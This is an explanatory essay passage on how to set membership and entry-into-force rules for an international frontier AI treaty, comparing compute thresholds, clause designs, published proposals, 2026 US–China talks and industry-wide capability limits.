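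The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but this share doesn't show that the inspection problem caused the spending. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases, and governments may cite security when they simply don't want limits. The best evidence is the change between the two rounds of INF talks, because the weapons and the rivals stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also came to power between the rounds. Jane Vaynman later argued that leadership changes and social unrest can themselves make agreement possible, according to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

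AI data centres look like a hard case. They are as easy to find as battleships were, but inspectors would have to go inside to check what the chips are doing, and the same building may hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and work for the armed forces. AI also has the two features that, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), together make limits hardest to agree: its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart, and it is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces.

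*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is more optimistic. It finds that, with preparation, verifying an AI treaty could pose problems no worse than those nuclear negotiators handled. That preparation includes developing an equivalent of the INF sensor for chips, so that inspectors can check them without exposing private data.

The inspection problem also affects how many states should belong. If every member inspects every other, two members need two inspection arrangements, five need 20 and ten need 90, and each arrangement may expose secrets to a rival. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Each member would then need only one arrangement, but would have to trust an inspectorate that may employ its rivals' citizens. A state with nothing to inspect adds no secrets to protect, though its citizens could become inspectors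 whom the other members have to trust.

### How many states a limit on military AI needs

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare past attempts to ban or restrict weapons. They conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that limits on particular uses may be possible. Success depends partly on whether states want the limit, which means weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. It also depends on whether the limit is practical, and one of their tests for this is how many states have to cooperate.

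They expect this test to be difficult for AI, because the technology is commercial and spreads easily. But the number of states that must join depends on the military use. The nine nuclear-armed states would be enough for a rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. At least four of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China, had publicly accepted that principle by the end of 2024. A rule on cheap drones that select their own targets would need almost every state with an army, and might still not cover armed groups.

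The first rule is also much easier to accept, since few leaders want to hand over that decision. Progress on it is therefore not evidence that the same governments would limit systems they expect to win battles with. More states have joined the declarations on military AI, but these create no legal duties, so they do little to show whether governments would accept such limits.

Scharre and Lamberth favour continued talks among governments and researchers because views about a weapon's value can change as armed forces learn how it performs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and gives researchers a leading role. It cites work on how American specialists developed the idea of nuclear arms control and passed it to Soviet officials.

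The nuclear precedent suggests that experts can help, especially by defining what a treaty prohibits and finding ways to detect violations without exposing secrets. Better detection could let rivals accept a limit that they would now refuse, but the limit would still need the agreement of just as many states.

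## Setting the membership rule of a frontier AI agreement

Drafters setting the membership rule of a frontier AI agreement make six decisions in order, because each depends on the ones before it. They name the risk, list the states that can cause it now or during the treaty's life, and add the states that control what those states need to build frontier AI. They then choose the condition for the treaty to enter into force, decide how to treat states that don't join, and provide for changes as capability spreads. Older treaties offer entry-into-force clauses to copy, but each was written for the states that mattered to its own subject, such as landmines, so drafters need the list of states before they choose a clause.

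### From a risk to a list of states

The agreement must define the risk in terms of an activity that governments can locate. Defining it as "harm from AI" would put all 193 UN members on the list, since people misuse AI everywhere. Defining it as "loss of control over a model during training" would limit the list to states where somebody can train such a model. Drafters then need a technical threshold for which training counts.

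The limit an agreement sets on training compute largely determines how many states have to join. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which he describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

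The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is over the draft treaty's limit but 25 times below Belfield's. With the lower limit, the list has to include every state where somebody could train a model at a quarter of R1's scale, while with the higher one it may need only the home states of a few very large companies. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous work but requires a bigger coalition to enforce.

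The list also has to include states that will become capable while the treaty lasts. A rough estimate is:

years until a state can cross the limit = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The gap is how many times more effective computing power the state needs to reach the limit than it has now. Yearly growth is the factor by which the state's effective computing power rises each year, through more chips and better algorithms. A state that is 20 times short and triples its effective computing power each year will cross the limit in 2.7 years, so it belongs on the list for a five-year treaty. At the same growth rate, a state that is 1,000 times short needs 6.3 years, so drafters can leave it for a later revision. The formula ignores shortcuts such as stealing a model or renting a data centre abroad, so it is safer to include doubtful cases.

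The states that control inputs are easier to identify. Belfield compares AI chips with the nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Almost any list of the states that control AI inputs would include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

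Taiwan is a necessary supplier, but including it raises a legal problem because China would object to a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. An AI treaty could use a formula similar to that of the World Trade Organization, where China is a member and Taiwan belongs as a "separate customs territory". Alternatively, the United States could apply the export rules through its existing controls on chip technology, but Taiwan would then have obligations under the rules but no vote.

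### Three clauses for starting the treaty

Suppose the treaty restricts dangerous training, and its drafters are choosing between three entry-into-force clauses:

- Headcount: "This Agreement enters into force 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it."
- Named states: "This Agreement enters into force 90 days after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have ratified it."
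- Computing power: "This Agreement enters into force 90 days after the states that have ratified it together hold at least 80 per cent of the world's frontier computing power, according to the latest annual estimate of the technical panel."

The table tests them against the shares of computing power used earlier: 72 per cent for the United States, 10 per cent for China and 18 per cent for everyone else.

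| Clause | Smallest coalitions that satisfy it | Lowest coverage at the start | Who can block it alone | A third state that catches up first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ratifications | Any 40 states | Close to 0% | Nobody | Need not join and cannot block |
| United States and China | Those two | 82% | United States, China | Need not join and cannot block |
| 80% of computing power | United States and China, or the United States and others with 8% | 80% | United States | Can block once its share passes 20% |

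The headcount clause is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative. It would fail only if 154 of the 193 UN members stayed out. The UN members other than China that endorsed the Paris statement could bring the treaty into force with at most 18 per cent of the world's computing power between them. This clause would suit an agreement on reporting incidents, where each new member helps. But a treaty on training could take effect under it without changing what any frontier developer does.

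Requiring ratification by the United States and China before the treaty takes effect guarantees that it covers both from the start. It also gives each a veto like the one that has kept the 1996 nuclear test ban out of force, although two ratifications are much easier to get than the 44 that the test ban requires. Either government could use its veto to delay the treaty or demand weaker terms. Until both ratify, other states could apply the treaty provisionally among themselves, which the Vienna Convention allows if the text provides for it.

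The computing-power clause, apparently a compromise, could let the treaty start without China, the second-largest builder. A state can block the treaty on its own only if its share exceeds 100 per cent minus the threshold, or 20 per cent here, and China's share is well below that. The United States could therefore meet the threshold with a group of partners, such as the other Pax Silica signatories if they hold at least 8 per cent.

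Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. To make China's ratification necessary, the threshold has to be above 90 per cent. But the United States and China together have only 82 per cent, so they could no longer start the treaty by themselves, and a group of smaller states could block it. For the two to be both necessary and sufficient, the threshold has to satisfy:

100 − China's share < threshold ≤ US share + China's share

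With these shares, the threshold would have to be above 90 and no higher than 82, which is impossible. A suitable threshold exists only if China has more computing power than all the other states outside the United States put together.

The answer also changes with the measure of capability.

| Measure | United States | China | Others | Who can block an 80% clause alone | Who can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
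| Computing power since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | United States | United States with China, or with others holding 8% |
| Computing power acquired in early 2026 | 78% | 10% | 12% | United States | United States with any states holding 2% |
| American and Chinese notable models, 2025 | 62.5% | 37.5% | Not counted | United States, China | Only the two together |
| Models at the very frontier, 2023–2025 | 100% | 0% | 0% | United States | United States alone |

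The choice of measure decides whether China has a veto. Under the measure in the last row, the United States could bring the treaty into force alone, so a clause of this kind also needs a minimum number of parties. The ozone treaty had such a minimum, and it based its shares on a fixed past year, which prevented later disputes over the figures. A fixed year has a drawback for AI, because a list of shares from 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028.

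Suppose a third state builds enough computing power to hold a quarter of the world total, while every other state's computing power stays the same. The American share falls to 54 per cent and the Chinese share to 7.5 per cent. If the treaty has not yet taken effect, the newcomer can block the computing-power clause, because all the other states together have only 75 per cent. If the treaty is already in effect with the United States and China as its only members, its coverage drops from 82 to 61.5 per cent, but it stays in force.

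For a treaty on frontier training, the best of these clauses is the one that names the two states. The necessary states are few and known, and a list identifies them more reliably than an indirect formula. But an entry-into-force clause works only once, so the treaty needs other provisions for states that catch up later.

### Outsiders and later builders

The treaty can ignore outsiders, reward them for joining or penalize them for staying out. For AI, the most practical penalty is to withhold advanced chips. A clause could read: "No party shall export advanced AI chips to a state outside this Agreement unless the Council finds that the state observes its limits and accepts its inspections." The exception follows the ozone treaty, which spared non-members that could prove they complied. It lets a government cooperate without the political difficulty of ratifying, and it makes the penalty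 easier to defend. It would also keep the membership count below the number of states that comply, but that is a problem only if the treaty is judged by its membership count.

The treaty's technical limit, like its membership, will need revising. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then about 15 months after DeepSeek-R1 was trained, a developer could match it without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues accept that negotiators or members may have to change the numbers, and warn that new methods of development could make the whole agreement less effective.

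Scher and colleagues propose a US–China council that could admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but the first two members would decide whether to share control. A written admission rule would be fairer, but one that gives a seat to any state with enough computing power would reward states for building more of it. A better rule would offer seats to states that supply essential inputs or contribute inspectors.

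Two further clauses would cover the most dangerous changes. One would suspend all members' duties if the United States or China withdrew. The other would require the council to meet within 30 days of finding that an outsider could carry out prohibited training within a year. The members could then offer the outsider terms, cut off its supplies, or change their own duties before it caught up. A year's warning would be of little use if the council took six months to agree on the finding.

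### Four published designs

The draft treaty and Belfield's scheme differ on which states come first, and two other designs give less weight to the states that build frontier AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whether each jurisdiction oversees AI properly. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips. The newest proposal comes from Britain, whose AI industry is smaller than America's. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" to be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

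| Design | Who must join | What draws others in | How members would check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China first, then nearly all states | Influence of the two leaders, access to computing for permitted uses, security; sanctions if necessary | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers |
| Belfield | United States and its allies first, rivals later | Access to advanced chips | Reports on chip use, audits of data centres, a chip registry, independent tests of models |
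| Trager and colleagues | No named states, but enough large markets to make exclusion costly | Trade with members and access to chips | An international body certifies each jurisdiction |
| Manchester Compact | Britain would lead, through the G20 | A say in shared standards | Incident reports and independent safety checks |

The strongest objection to the draft treaty on superintelligence, which the United States and China would lead, is that the American government does not want to join it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They reply that racing to build superintelligence is worse, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risks that governments accept elsewhere. They also want a text ready in case leaders change their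 minds, and include a plan for introducing it in stages.

The second part of that reply is stronger than the first. A government that puts the chance of extinction near zero has no reason to accept the comparison, but a text prepared in advance takes little work to draft and could save months in a crisis. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might support a halt because of unemployment, misuse or military instability. Those worries are more widely shared, though most would justify a treaty narrower than a decades-long halt.

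They expect a coalition with both the United States and China to attract nearly every other state, which is probably too confident. Both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons. The draft does provide for states that do this, with sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project.

Its checks also leave a gap, because groups of up to 16 H100s could stay outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take two years to reach the prohibited level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. Members would therefore have to rely on honesty, informants or intelligence to find many of the smaller runs.

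**Belfield's four institutions.** Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions that could start separately. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency, similar to the body that inspects nuclear plants, would then monitor their rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in a joint project with companies. In the project's last phase, they would seek agreements with their adversaries.

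His methods of checking are meant to avoid exposing secrets. In one, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which would ease some of the fears that have blocked inspections in arms control.

The main objection is that the scheme gives China a strong reason to make its own chips, and would have little to offer China once it did. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. Belfield can answer that the supply chain is extremely concentrated, and Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind". This is a fair defence for the next few years, but a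 weaker one if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or training no longer needed huge data centres.

Trager and his co-authors propose an organisation that would certify jurisdictions, modelled partly on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping standards. Certifying states instead of companies keeps the task manageable and leaves each government to regulate its own developers. The proposal's weak point is its import ban, because customs officers can't see whether AI contributed to a product. The ozone treaty's members had the same problem with goods made using CFCs.

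A defender of the scheme can reply that officers need to know only where the product came from, because the certificate belongs to the jurisdiction. This works for a chatbot sold directly from an uncertified state, but not so well for a car assembled in a certified state with parts designed by software from an uncertified one. The scheme, like a club that relies on tariffs, is also much more likely to bring in a third or fourth builder than to bring in the United States.

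**Middle powers first** The Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Britain has some standing to propose this because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain can lead on guardrails only with the United States and China on board. The United States is moving in the other direction. In September, a White House official said it would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

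Supporters of acting first can rightly reply that incident reporting and testing are useful before the builders accept any limits, and that negotiators will work faster later if other states have already agreed on definitions. The G20 is also a sensible place to start because, unlike a club of middle powers, it includes the United States and China. However, it works by consensus, so either can block or weaken the text. If Britain wanted rules with any depth, it might do better to adopt them with a smaller group and leave the agreement open for the builders to join.

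### Where talks between the United States and China stand

By December 2026, the two states that the named-state clause requires were talking about AI at the highest level, but had not announced any binding agreement. The most concrete steps came from President Trump's summit with President Xi in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, according to which the two countries established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the talks are only about systems far beyond human ability.)

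The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. It lists no agreement on AI, though the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

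The subject of Xi's remark depends on the translation. The version on the Chinese government's website uses "safety risks", while Xinhua's uses "security risks". The usual Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both. In English, "safety" suggests accidents and loss of control, while "security" suggests attacks and espionage, so an official planning a joint agenda would need to ask which was meant.

The American account goes further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear because he first described the rule as covering "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but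 the second might not.

The two accounts don't contradict each other, since governments choose what to include in them. But only the American side has described a military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. A record of participation should therefore list the agreement as a political understanding reported by one party, with no published text. The incident channel has a clearer purpose, but neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's remarks mentions whether the channel is operating or the dialogue has met.

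Other decisions that week show how far the two governments are from a treaty on frontier training. At the same gathering in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. A government that holds this view will see a limit on its own developers as a loss of security, whatever China promises in return.

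The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Publishing a text on military AI or setting a date for the incident channel to begin work would be progress. Neither step would satisfy the named-state clause, but either would give officials practice in sharing information they would otherwise keep from a rival.

### Agreements between companies

AI developers could also make an agreement among themselves, and the parties to count would then be companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, developers would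 need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word or part of a word in a test passage, the model gives a probability, p, to the one that actually comes next. Then:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

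A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without the required safeguards.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on computing power, because developers can't use better algorithms to get around it in the same way. But companies can measure perplexity only once training is under way, whereas they can estimate a run's computing power in advance. Results also depend on the test passage and on how the model divides up words, so companies would have to agree on both. More seriously, a developer can train a model to use tools or solve long problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so its abilities could rise a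 good deal while its perplexity stayed the same.

An agreement among companies would have few parties. Belfield thought in 2024 that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Companies could agree quickly, without waiting for any parliament, and they know more than governments about what their models can do. Analysts could measure coverage and outside lag for companies as they do for states. If every leading American developer signed and no Chinese developer did, the agreement could cover all of the very best models, yet the leading outsider might reach the limit in three to five months.

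Companies also can't bind new competitors, including any that a signatory's founders could leave to start. Under competition law, rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel unless governments exempt them. A government could also order a company to continue development. OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in building the most capable systems.

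For these reasons, an agreement among companies would work best alongside one among states. Companies could develop and test the measure, and governments could then write it into law for every developer on their territory, including those that never signed.
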